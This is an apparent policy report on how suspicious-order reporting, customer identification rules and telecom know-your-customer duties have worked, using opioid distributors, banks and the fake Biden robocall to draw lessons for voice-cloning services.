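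In 2012 a new committee at Cardinal reviewed its largest buyers and cut the pharmacy's limit to 75,005. Cardinal reported ten of the pharmacy's orders to the DEA as suspicious that year, all after the second of two cuts. Counts of suspicious orders therefore depend as much on the distributor's limits as on its customers' behavior. A cloning company that defined suspicious use for itself could similarly keep both its paying customers and a clean record by choosing a loose definition.

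Limits could work when a distributor set them low and enforced them. In 2007, H.D. Smith's monthly sales of hydrocodone to Tug Valley Pharmacy, also in Williamson, rose from 19,100 doses to 224,400 within five months. The limits it introduced in 2008 held the pharmacy to under 50,000 a month.

### Why a refusal by one distributor did not stop the pills

A distributor sees its own sales to a pharmacy but not its competitors' sales, so several distributors could each supply a modest amount without noticing that the total was excessive. Pharmacies keeping separate paper logbooks had a similar problem, but distributors could partly solve it by asking a pharmacy for a record of everything it dispensed, including how customers paid and which doctors wrote the prescriptions. Some distributors asked only occasionally.

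Pharmacies could also move between suppliers. McKesson dropped the pharmacy Family Discount for "compliance reasons" after 2007, then took it back in 2010 without considering why the relationship had ended. H.D. Smith suspended Family Discount's hydrocodone orders in 2011 but took the pharmacy back in 2015, soon after two other distributors had stopped dealing with it. The pharmacy could stay in the legal market by switching to another licensed company.

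Manufacturers and distributors send the DEA records of their sales of the main controlled drugs, about 90 million transactions a year, which it stores in a database called ARCOS. The DEA could have used these records to see the whole market, but its investigators mostly used them to strengthen cases they had already opened. Officials blamed errors in the records, which took staff a long time to correct. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) also found that some companies reported only monthly or quarterly, so the DEA often waited a full year for complete data.

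Neither problem explains what happened in Kermit, where the excess lasted for years and was too large to be the result of any plausible error. Robert Patterson, then the DEA's acting head, agreed at a 2018 hearing that the raw figures alone would have revealed it. Later results also suggest that the data were usable. In early 2018 DEA analysts searched 80 million transaction reports, along with other records, and sent 366 leads to field offices, which opened 188 active investigations.

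### Reports that nobody followed up

Some distributors did report suspicious orders. In two months of 2008, H.D. Smith reported 67 orders from Tug Valley Pharmacy and told the DEA that two doctors had written about 87% of the pharmacy's hydrocodone prescriptions. AmerisourceBergen reported 36 of the pharmacy's orders in 2009 and stopped supplying it. Both doctors eventually lost or surrendered their registrations, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee found no sign that the DEA had acted against the pharmacy itself. In 2015, seven years after H.D. Smith's warning, the DEA cited sales to Tug Valley in a case against another distributor, Miami-Luken.

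The reports were also scattered. In 2008 the DEA set up a central database for them, but most companies sent theirs to field offices, which never entered them. The database held reports from eight of the about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors that had a duty to report. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General asked for the field offices' reports, the DEA couldn't find them.

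Large numbers of poor reports also caused problems. Until 2008 McKesson met its duty by sending local DEA offices monthly printouts of large orders, many of which it had already filled. McKesson says some offices asked it to stop because the printouts were useless and overwhelmed their fax machines. It then reported only customers it had dropped. Between May 2008 and July 2013 it blocked 1,934 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone from West Virginia pharmacies and reported none of them.

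Even a prompt, well-founded report had an effect only if the DEA acted on it. In 2006 the DEA had two diversion investigators in West Virginia. Its strongest tool was an order that suspends a registration immediately, but it issued fewer of these as deaths rose, from 58 in the 2011 fiscal year to five in 2015. Agency lawyers had begun to demand more evidence, sometimes including medical experts, and prosecutors often asked the DEA to hold off while they built criminal cases. The DEA also sets national production limits, and it allowed manufacturers to make more than four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002.

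### What the penalties changed

DEA officials met McKesson in 2005 and 2006 to warn it about sales to illegal internet pharmacies, and sent all distributors three letters about their duties. In May 2008 McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders and agreed to report them in future, but it reported none from West Virginia for another five years.

| Year | McKesson's suspicious order reports on West Virginia pharmacies | Hydrocodone and oxycodone doses it shipped to the state |
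|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0 | 23.7 million |
| 2010 | 0 | 22.2 million |
| 2012 | 0 | 26.4 million |
| 2013 | 992 (from August) | 27.9 million |
| 2014 | 3,346 | 32.0 million |
| 2015 | 2,603 | 40.7 million |
| 2016 | 1,954 | 36.5 million |

Reporting began on 1 August 2013, less than five months after the DEA served a warrant and subpoena for records at a McKesson warehouse in Colorado. The committee concluded that the investigation prompted the change, and the timing supports that. The inspection, which threatened the warehouse's registration, apparently led to reporting after meetings, letters and a fine had failed to. In January 2017 McKesson paid a record $150 million and accepted responsibility for failing to report orders at various times since 2009.

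McKesson's shipments to the state rose by 54% between 2012 and 2015, as the company went from filing no suspicious order reports to filing thousands. Some of the increase may have come from pharmacies that other distributors had dropped, and shipments might have risen further without the reports. But these figures provide no evidence that reporting reduced the supply.

### Shared data after 2018

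Congress addressed the two information gaps in October 2018 by passing the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act. The act requires the DEA to tell distributors, at least quarterly, how many companies supply a given pharmacy and how much of each opioid the pharmacy receives in total. Distributors must also send each suspicious order report to both DEA headquarters and the local DEA office. The act gave the DEA a year to build a central database, and by 2024 DEA staff were telling companies to report to a single central system.

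The three large distributors also settled claims by most states and thousands of local governments, in an agreement announced in 2021 and finalised in 2022. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, to refuse and report suspicious orders, and to keep sales staff out of decisions about those orders. An independent clearinghouse would combine their sales data so that each could see a pharmacy's total purchases. These terms directly address the failures in West Virginia, including the pressure on Cardinal's staff to keep a customer.

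There is little public evidence on whether the new systems work. The number of reports does not show this, since a distributor can file thousands to protect itself. The DEA would need to publish how many reports lead to an investigation, and how many of the pharmacies it finds breaking the law had already been reported.

### The Huntington and Cabell County lawsuit

The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued the three distributors in 2017, and the case went to trial. The city and county alleged that the companies had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community, by repeatedly shipping more opioids than any legitimate market could need. The companies had sent 81 million pills to the county over eight years, according to Newsday.

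In July 2022 Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors, finding that they had acted in good faith, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) explains. The federal appeals court asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance under state law, but that court declined to answer, according to the law firm Dechert. In October 2025 the appeals court decided for itself that such claims were possible, threw out Faber's judgment and sent the case back to him. The distributors again faced the possibility of paying for a $2.5 billion plan to treat and prevent addiction.

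Faber ruled for the distributors a second time in November 2026, finding that the city and county had not proved that the companies' pills created a public nuisance (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). The plaintiffs can still appeal.

The case shows how hard it is to hold a company that failed to monitor its customers liable for later harm. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, pharmacists filled them, and some patients sold the pills, so a distributor can argue that several independent decisions came between its shipments and an overdose. A cloning service could make the same argument about its customer's decisions. The threat of trial still led to the national settlement, whose monitoring terms go further than the DEA's regulation.

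### Patients and pharmacies turned away

A lower limit stops lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. A pharmacy's purchases can jump because a neighbouring pharmacy has closed or a hospice has opened nearby. The DEA also accepts, in its *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting*, that a looted pharmacy may need to replace its stock. A spokesperson for AmerisourceBergen, quoted by Legal Newsline, described distributors as walking "a legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicines and preventing diversion.

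Complaints about refused orders became more common after the national settlement. In March 2023 Christina Jewett and Ellen Gabler of the New York Times reported that pharmacists could not get enough of some controlled medicines, including drugs for anxiety and attention deficit disorder. Some did not know their limits until a distributor stopped an order. Keeping the limits secret makes it harder for a dishonest pharmacy to order just under them, but it also prevents an honest one from planning. Fear of penalties encourages distributors to refuse doubtful orders, but patients suffer most of the harm from wrongful refusals.

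The most troubling refusals involve buprenorphine, an opioid that treats opioid addiction and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. Because it is a controlled drug, a pharmacy that starts serving many patients in treatment can look like one that has started supplying dealers. For *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers*, Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) had callers posing as patients phone 921 pharmacies in counties with high overdose rates. About one in five would not dispense it. The audit shows a shortage where the medicine was most needed, but it can't show how many refusals came from fear of distributors or the DEA, since low demand and prejudice against people with addictions also play a part.

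No distributor appears to publish how many of the orders it blocks turn out to be legitimate, so it is unclear how many of McKesson's 10,000 reports from West Virginia involved lawful orders.

### Heroin and fentanyl

Restricting pills could also push people already addicted toward more dangerous drugs. As early as 2011, an internal DEA report on West Virginia described patients who turned to street dealers after their doctors cut them off.

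The best-known studies of this effect examine a change to a product, not suspicious order reporting. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to crush for a rapid high. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher before the change. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that the new tablet did not reduce combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, because each death it prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

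Results in Florida were more encouraging. Starting in 2010, the state and the DEA acted against "pill mills", clinics and pharmacies that supplied opioids with little or no medical justification. *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks et al., 2016) compared Florida with North Carolina and estimated that the measures prevented about 1,000 deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months. The data end in 2012, before illicit fentanyl spread through the eastern United States, so they do not show whether the benefit lasted.

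Timing may help reconcile these results. Nearly 80% of people who began misusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid, according to figures cited by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Stopping the excess shipments of 2006 could have kept some people from becoming addicted. By the time McKesson began reporting in 2013, many people were already dependent, and a smaller supply of pills could lead to more heroin use. No study appears to isolate the effect of suspicious order reports on either group, and distributors filed few reports for most of the period when they could have helped most.

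## What did customer identification achieve in banking?

Drug distributors already knew which pharmacies they were supplying, so their record is weak evidence about identity checks. Banking is a better test, because governments have required banks to identify customers for decades and researchers have tried to get round the rules. Identification helps investigators follow money once they suspect someone, but nobody has shown that it reduces money laundering (making criminal earnings look legitimate).

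### How the layers fit together

*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes the American system as a ratchet, in which Congress often added a duty after learning how people had evaded the existing ones. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers' accounts and report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspected wrongdoing. Congress has never raised the threshold for these currency transaction reports, though $10,000 in 1970 was worth roughly $80,000 today, so the reports now cover many more ordinary transactions.

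In the 1980s Congress made it illegal to split up deposits to stay under the reporting limit. Banks also had to start watching for transactions that made no sense for a particular customer. When a bank finds one, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

The USA PATRIOT Act introduced formal identity checks after the attacks of September 2001. A bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify them against documents or other records. It must also learn enough about the customer to recognise unusual activity later. A 2016 rule extended the checks to the beneficial owners of companies, the people who really own or control them. Before that, a criminal could open an account in a company's name and the bank might never learn who controlled the company.

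Most other countries follow similar standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its recommendations cover customer identification, company ownership, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. They also apply to businesses such as casinos, estate agents, lawyers and firms that set up companies. The FATF cannot compel a country to comply, but it publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and banks in those countries can lose access to foreign banks.

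### Millions of reports, and the few that start a case

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts only 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. The three-month difference between the two periods can't explain the gap, so the two sources probably count filings differently. Either total is far more than the just over 60,000 filed in 1996.

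In the 2025 fiscal year, 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened began with one of these filings, mostly suspicious activity reports. The main suspect appeared in at least one filing in about 89% of investigations, but that is a weaker measure of new leads because the filing may not have helped. Two-thirds of the main suspects had a currency transaction report, which anyone who runs a busy cash business will collect.

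The FBI linked 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime, and 15% of those into international terrorism, to one or both types of report. But only about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, fewer than one in 200 of those filed that year, named a subject of an investigation in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. This figure understates the reports' use, because other agencies search the same database and a report can become useful years later.

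Investigators value the reports. In a Government Accountability Office survey covering 2015 to 2018, 72% of respondents at six agencies had used them in existing investigations. FinCEN's own survey found that 91% of users thought the information was valuable, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. FinCEN and the IRS also have an interest in showing that the reports are worth collecting.

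A bank risks a penalty if it misses a launderer but usually faces none for filing a useless report, so it has good reason to file when in doubt. A similar incentive led to McKesson's unread printouts of large drug orders. Judge and Kashyap caution that filings could also have grown because of more fraud or better detection, and the public data don't separate these explanations.

### The argument that the system fails

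Critics usually begin with the money governments recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows. People usually quote its estimate of 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the figure at 1.1% in 2016.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount recovered. Pol acknowledged that the data were poor and the findings "cannot be definitive."

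The least certain number is the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe. But even if the true total were a tenth of Pol's estimate, authorities would still be recovering only 1% of it. The cost figures are also uncertain. One widely quoted total, $274 billion worldwide in 2022, comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products to banks. Banks also use the same staff and software to enforce economic sanctions, so not all of the cost should be attributed to fighting money laundering.

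A more serious problem is that recovered money is a poor measure of success. A system that deterred every launderer from using banks would seize nothing, so it would look like a complete failure by Pol's measure. Deterrence has to be measured in other ways, such as by a fall in crime or a rise in the price of laundering.

Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research in 2025 and found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, according to a summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Researchers could see the price of methamphetamine triple when its ingredients ran short, but there seems to be no comparable record of what launderers charge, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

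*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) is the best attempt to measure cause and effect. The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, on a schedule it sets in advance, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years around an evaluation. The paper compares countries under evaluation with countries waiting their turn. Evaluated countries detected 31% more money laundering cases, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years.

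Fracassi and his co-authors warn against reading this as proof that the rules don't reduce crime. The crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short to show an effect. Better detection can also raise recorded crime while deterrence lowers actual crime. Their study measures the whole package of standards, so it can't isolate the effect of identity checks. They also cite research on Colombia, where deposits by criminal entities fell after the authorities tightened enforcement. That is some evidence of deterrence at banks, though the criminals may have moved their money elsewhere.

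### Names that investigators can search

Identity records are most clearly useful after a crime. Under Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with a named suspect. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Some will have been false matches, but the search would be nearly useless if customers could open accounts under any name.

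In another programme, FinCEN asks its counterparts abroad to help freeze fraudulent transfers reported by victims or their banks. In 2025 the programme handled reports of $363 million, and its partners froze half. Victims got back $95.5 million that year. Phone scams accounted for only about $19 million of the frozen money. These cases were all reported in time, so the 50% rate can't be applied to fraud in general.

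Both programmes rely on stolen money passing through other regulated institutions, which can identify the next account holder or hold the payment. Cloning services lack this safeguard because a downloaded recording leaves no such trail.

### The experiment with anonymous companies

Rules that look strict on paper may still be easy to avoid. International standards expect firms that set up companies to identify their customers, because criminals can use an untraceable shell company to hold property or a bank account while hiding its owner. Most shell companies, which have a legal identity but little or no business of their own, are lawful. In 2011 and 2012, three political scientists tested the identification rule by trying to buy shell companies.

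In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. Posing as consultants who wanted a company, they asked about confidentiality and which identity documents they would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. One presented a low-risk customer from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. Others came from an official-sounding consultant in a country with a reputation for corruption, or from someone working for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, a profile meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Further versions mentioned legal penalties or offered extra payment for confidentiality.

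A firm had to ask for a certified copy of government photo identification to meet the standard. Firms did not ask for one in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identification at all. The table gives the results for the international sample as shares of all emails, including unanswered ones.

| Customer or message | No ID requested | Weaker ID requested | Certified ID requested | Refused | No reply |
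|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 9% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 45% |
| Corruption risk | 9% | 14% | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Terrorism risk | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% | 58% |
| Mention of penalties | 8% | 19% | 16% | 8% | 50% |
| Offer of extra payment | 6% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 50% |

On average, a low-risk customer would have to write to 11 or 12 firms to find one that asked for no documents, and a customer who looked corrupt would have to write to about as many. A customer who looked like a terrorist financier would have to write to 18 or 19, which is easy for someone who can send the same email to all of them.

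With an offer of extra payment, requests for certified documents fell from 19% to 14% of emails. The researchers emphasise this as a sharp reduction, but their table also shows that offers of a company with no documents fell and more firms didn't reply. The extra payment may have made some firms laxer, but it didn't make a fully anonymous company easier to find.

Firms in tax havens followed the customer identification rule more often than firms in rich countries. In a separate American sample, only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification. Many American states did not regulate these firms at all, while several countries that regulated them had nearly perfect compliance. This contrast is strong evidence that inspection and licensing matter, although those countries may have differed in other ways, such as facing more pressure from foreign governments.

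Official ratings hardly reflected these differences. A government can pass the required law without making firms obey it. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the FATF's grades for each country with the behaviour of firms there. The grades for company ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none.

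The experiment stopped before any purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. An anonymous company also needs a bank account to move money through a bank, which gives the bank another chance to stop it. The same researchers therefore contacted thousands of banks on behalf of shell companies with different risk profiles. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports the results.

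Banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. The amount of money on offer didn't sway them either, so greed is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think habit and standard procedure fit the results better. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports a partial exception in that signs of terrorism risk increased refusals. A rule that tells companies to look harder at risky customers may thus lead them to give every customer the same form.

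### How people get past the checks

Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a fixed threshold, still works, though it leaves a pattern that monitoring can find. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises FinCEN's analysis of reports about suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025. Banks flagged structuring and funnel accounts, in which people pay cash into one account from many places and someone withdraws it elsewhere. Money transfer companies and similar businesses more often reported that they could not verify any relationship between senders and recipients, citing this in 59% of their reports.

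Cash reports remain useful even though criminals know the threshold. According to the IRS, the cash reports it used in investigations had median amounts between $12,000 and $12,543. A threshold of $20,000 would therefore have excluded more than half of them. It would also have spared many honest businesses, a benefit the IRS figures don't measure.

Identity checks are weakest against straw customers. A money mule opens an account in their own name, or lends out an existing one, and passes on other people's money for a fee. Some mules know what they are doing, while others think they have found a job or a romantic partner. Their documents are genuine and their faces match, so stricter checks of either would not catch them. The bank has to notice suspicious activity, such as a student's account that receives payments from strangers and is emptied within the hour. A cloning service would face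 the same problem if a scammer paid someone to open an account, but it would have less evidence because it doesn't see the victims' payments.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine identification number with a made-up name. It can go unnoticed longer than ordinary identity theft because no such person exists to notice a strange bill and complain, and the number's real owner may be a child who won't apply for credit for years. Comparing an applicant's details across several independent records can expose the mismatch, but it can also flag immigrants and young adults who have few records.

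Remote account opening adds another weakness, because the bank sees only images. The customer typically photographs an identity document and takes a picture or video of their own face, and software compares the two. In November 2024, FinCEN alerted financial institutions to fraud using deepfakes. Since then, the threats to documents and to faces have developed differently.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested publicly available image generators and examined the results as a document specialist would. The images looked plausible at first glance but didn't reproduce the printing textures and security features of real documents. The paper also examined OnlyFake and VerifTools, two underground services that sell images of fake documents, and both seemed to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role. Even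 so, media reports describe OnlyFake's images passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies.

These findings are compatible, because a fake that fails expert inspection can still pass a quick automated check of a photograph. Vinogradov examined selected examples qualitatively and did not measure how often fakes get through. Generators have also kept improving, so his result may not apply to newer models.

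Singapore's financial regulator warned in 2025 that criminals could use face swaps and reenactment to impersonate real people, or invent new ones, when opening accounts. A cloning service that verified customers by comparing a selfie with a passport would be vulnerable to the same techniques. As cloning software improves, that check becomes less reliable unless the service also confirms that a live person is in front of the camera.

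### TD Bank, and a lighter touch in Washington

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) puts the penalties at more than $3 billion. Regulators also capped the bank's American assets. The Justice Department said that for about six years TD had not automatically monitored 92% of its transaction volume, or roughly $18.3 trillion.

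TD had customer records but didn't compare most customer activity with them. Its failure resembles Cardinal Health's unexplained increases in drug limits more than the shell company sellers' failure to ask for a passport. TD was not unusual in breaking the rules. Nazzari and Reuter found that regulators had fined nearly every large American and western European bank for money laundering violations, and that large fines had, if anything, raised banks' share prices. An asset cap may work better because it restricts future business instead of charging for past conduct. In McKesson's case, the threat to a warehouse's registration achieved more than an earlier fine had.

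American policy has since become more lenient in some respects. The FinCEN review lists three civil penalties for the 2025 fiscal year, the last dated 31 January 2025. Investigations take years, so eight months without another penalty don't by themselves prove a change of policy. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a federal database that Congress had ordered in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Banks' duty to identify the owners of corporate customers is separate, but the database would have given investigators another way to identify who was behind an American shell company.

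Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that FinCEN credits deregulation with $10 billion in savings. That figure does not account for lost investigative leads. FinCEN has meanwhile acted against foreign targets, including three Mexican financial institutions in June 2025 and Cambodia's Huione Group that October.

Others want to change how the reports are used rather than how many firms must file them. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security research institute RUSI, suggests moving resources from low-value reports to real-time information sharing between companies and the police. American banks can already share suspicions with each other under Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act. They cited this sharing in more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, a little over 1% of the total.

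### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can reduce its legal risk by refusing whole groups of customers, which bankers call de-risking. A small charity in a war zone or a shop that sends migrants' money home may earn the bank very little, while missing one criminal among such customers could cost it a large fine. Closing all the accounts is cheaper than investigating each one. The bank must keep suspicious activity reports secret, so it may also be unable to explain its decision to the customer.

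Poor countries suffer some of the worst effects. Nazzari and Reuter describe banks cutting ties with entire countries. In their example, South Sudan's failure to meet FATF standards has made international finance harder to obtain and reduced its development aid. Fracassi and his colleagues found that a country's trade fell by 3.7% on average in the four years after an evaluation, although foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Trade fell less where a country's rules became more like those of its trading partners.

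The Colombian research found that when banks lost deposits from criminal entities, they lent less to businesses that had nothing to do with crime. In the University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter observes that some banks overreach while others turn a blind eye. An industry can therefore flag many innocent customers while missing many criminals, and tightening the rules for everybody could increase false positives without catching more criminals.

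Judge and Kashyap argue that governments eventually face a trade-off between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving people access to banking. They think the present system wastes so much effort that it could improve on all three before having to sacrifice one for another. Customers lose privacy even when a bank never closes their accounts. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 confidential FinCEN documents, mostly suspicious activity reports, whose subjects may never have been found guilty of anything.

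In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for cases in which banks had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. The order may discourage some closures, but closing a small, unfamiliar customer's account without justification still usually costs a bank less than failing to notice a launderer.

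## What happened when phone carriers and cloud providers were told to know their customers?

American phone carriers and cloud providers don't yet have to check every new customer's identity the way banks do. Carriers have had a loosely worded duty to know their customers since 2020, and their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is considering a detailed replacement. A 2024 proposal for cloud providers appears to have stalled. The record therefore doesn't show whether strict checks would work in either industry. In the best-documented misuse of a cloned voice, the fake Biden call, several companies had a chance to ask questions and none did.

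### How a carrier vouches for a caller

Caller ID is easy to fake, or "spoof", because callers who use internet telephony can usually choose which number the recipient sees. To make caller ID more reliable, the FCC required carriers to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021, with some exceptions. The carrier that puts a call onto the network, known as the originating provider, attaches an encrypted signature with one of three levels, depending on how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's carrier can use the signature to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains the three levels.

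| Attestation | Can the carrier identify its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number shown? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, the call came from elsewhere, such as abroad | No |

An attestation covers only the phone number, so a scammer who rents a number legitimately can get an A-level attestation and then play a cloned voice on the call.

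A separate FCC rule requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The FCC declined to list specific steps in 2020 and again in 2023, so that carriers could adapt as callers changed tactics. As a result, a carrier with weak checks can believe it is complying and learn otherwise only after a customer makes an illegal call.

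### The fake Biden call

On Friday 19 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked the telemarketing firm Voice Broadcasting to prepare a robocall for Sunday night. The next morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who made the recording with ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Carpenter said the work took about 20 minutes and that he thought Biden's campaign had authorised it, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*.

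The message used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November instead of voting in Tuesday's New Hampshire primary. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer searched election filings for the treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden's name, and told Voice Broadcasting to display that person's number as the caller ID. Voice Broadcasting added a sentence inviting recipients to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. By 7:12 on Sunday evening it had placed 9,581 calls, using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life sent 3,978 of them to the phone network through a carrier called Lingo Telecom.

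Lingo signed all of those calls with an A. It first told the FCC that a switch had done this by accident. Later it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life, and produced a one-page form from July 2021. By ticking a box on the form, Life had agreed to identify its own customers and stated that it had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo had not checked either statement. The FCC ruled that a carrier could not meet its obligation with a blanket, tick-box agreement that shifted all the responsibility to the customer. Cloning services that accept a ticked box as proof of consent rely on much the same arrangement.

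The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a compliance plan, as the FCC's *Order* (2024) records. According to CyberScoop, the company also had to hire a senior manager who understood STIR/SHAKEN, train its staff, and report any breach of the system's rules within 15 days of discovering it.

The settlement requires Lingo to obtain each business customer's legal name, place of formation, tax or registration number, physical address and working phone number, with supporting records for most of these. Lingo must also learn what the customer sells, confirm that the business visibly exists (through a website or shop, for example), and record who is authorised to act for it. Life would probably have passed nearly all of these checks, because it was a real company and Lingo already knew who it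 was.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID, after he failed to respond to its case. The Truth in Caller ID Act, on which the fine was based, doesn't depend on what a call says, so Kramer could have played the same cloned voice from his own number without breaking it. Two weeks after the calls, the FCC had confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an older law restricting robocalls, but that law protects the person who answers the phone and gives no say to the person whose voice is cloned. New Hampshire also brought more than two dozen criminal charges against Kramer (Fortune, 2024), but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

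### Which company could have stopped it

| Link in the chain | What it knew | What might have stopped the call |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Carpenter's account, the voice and the script | Refusing to clone Biden |
| Voice Broadcasting | Kramer, the recording and the number to display | Asking for proof that Kramer could use the number or the voice |
| Life | Its sister company and the number | Asking the same questions |
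| Lingo | Life and the number | Checking the number and withholding the A |

Voice Broadcasting was the best placed of the four to detect the scheme. It knew its client and had the recording early enough to add a sentence to it. It also accepted an instruction to display someone else's phone number, and one call to that number would have exposed the scheme.

ElevenLabs could have prevented the recording by refusing to clone the president's voice or by asking for a consent statement from the speaker. An identity check would not have helped, because Carpenter was a real person who says he thought the job was legitimate. He resembles a straw customer, except that nobody needed to recruit him to pass a check. ElevenLabs closed his account afterward.

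The FCC's argument that Lingo would probably have discovered the hoax if it had followed sound customer checks seems too strong. If Lingo had checked and found no link between the number and Life, it should have given the calls a B attestation under STIR/SHAKEN. Calls with a B still go through, though other carriers are more likely to flag them. More than half of the calls also reached voters by routes other than Lingo. A better reason to blame the carriers is that regulators had already warned both Lingo and Life about apparently illegal robocalls, as Telecompetitor reported. A known history of complaints is a stronger reason to question a customer than a missing registration document.

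Investigators found Kramer by following the calls back through the phone companies. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo by 31 January, Lingo named Life, and on 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client. The companies knew who was paying them from ordinary business records and had not needed a passport. The link to ElevenLabs came from outside this chain, through a security company's analysis of the audio and Carpenter's interview with NBC News. If Kramer had posted the recording online instead of phoning it out, investigators would have had no carriers to question.

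### What the FCC proposed in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed replacing carriers' loose duty to know their customers with a specific one. The *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites banks' identification rules as a good model. Before giving a new or renewing customer access, a carrier would have to collect a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and alternative phone number. High-volume customers would also have to state what they would use the service for and give the IP address they would call from.

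Carriers would verify these details against records, such as a copy of an identity document or, for high-volume customers, company papers and evidence of a working business. The FCC listed warning signs that should prompt a closer look, including a virtual office, a new website or payment in cryptocurrency. It asked whether carriers should repeat the checks every year or only when something changed, such as when a dormant account suddenly sends thousands of calls. Carriers would keep the records for four years after the customer left, which matches the time limit for prosecuting the most serious violations.

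The penalty would start at $2,500 for each call. At that rate, the 2,000 calls the FCC verified in Lingo's case would have cost $5 million, five times what Lingo paid. As an alternative to fixed requirements, the FCC asked whether it should publish baseline expectations and offer a safe harbour to carriers that met them. It also asked whether carriers with good automated fraud detection could get the same protection.

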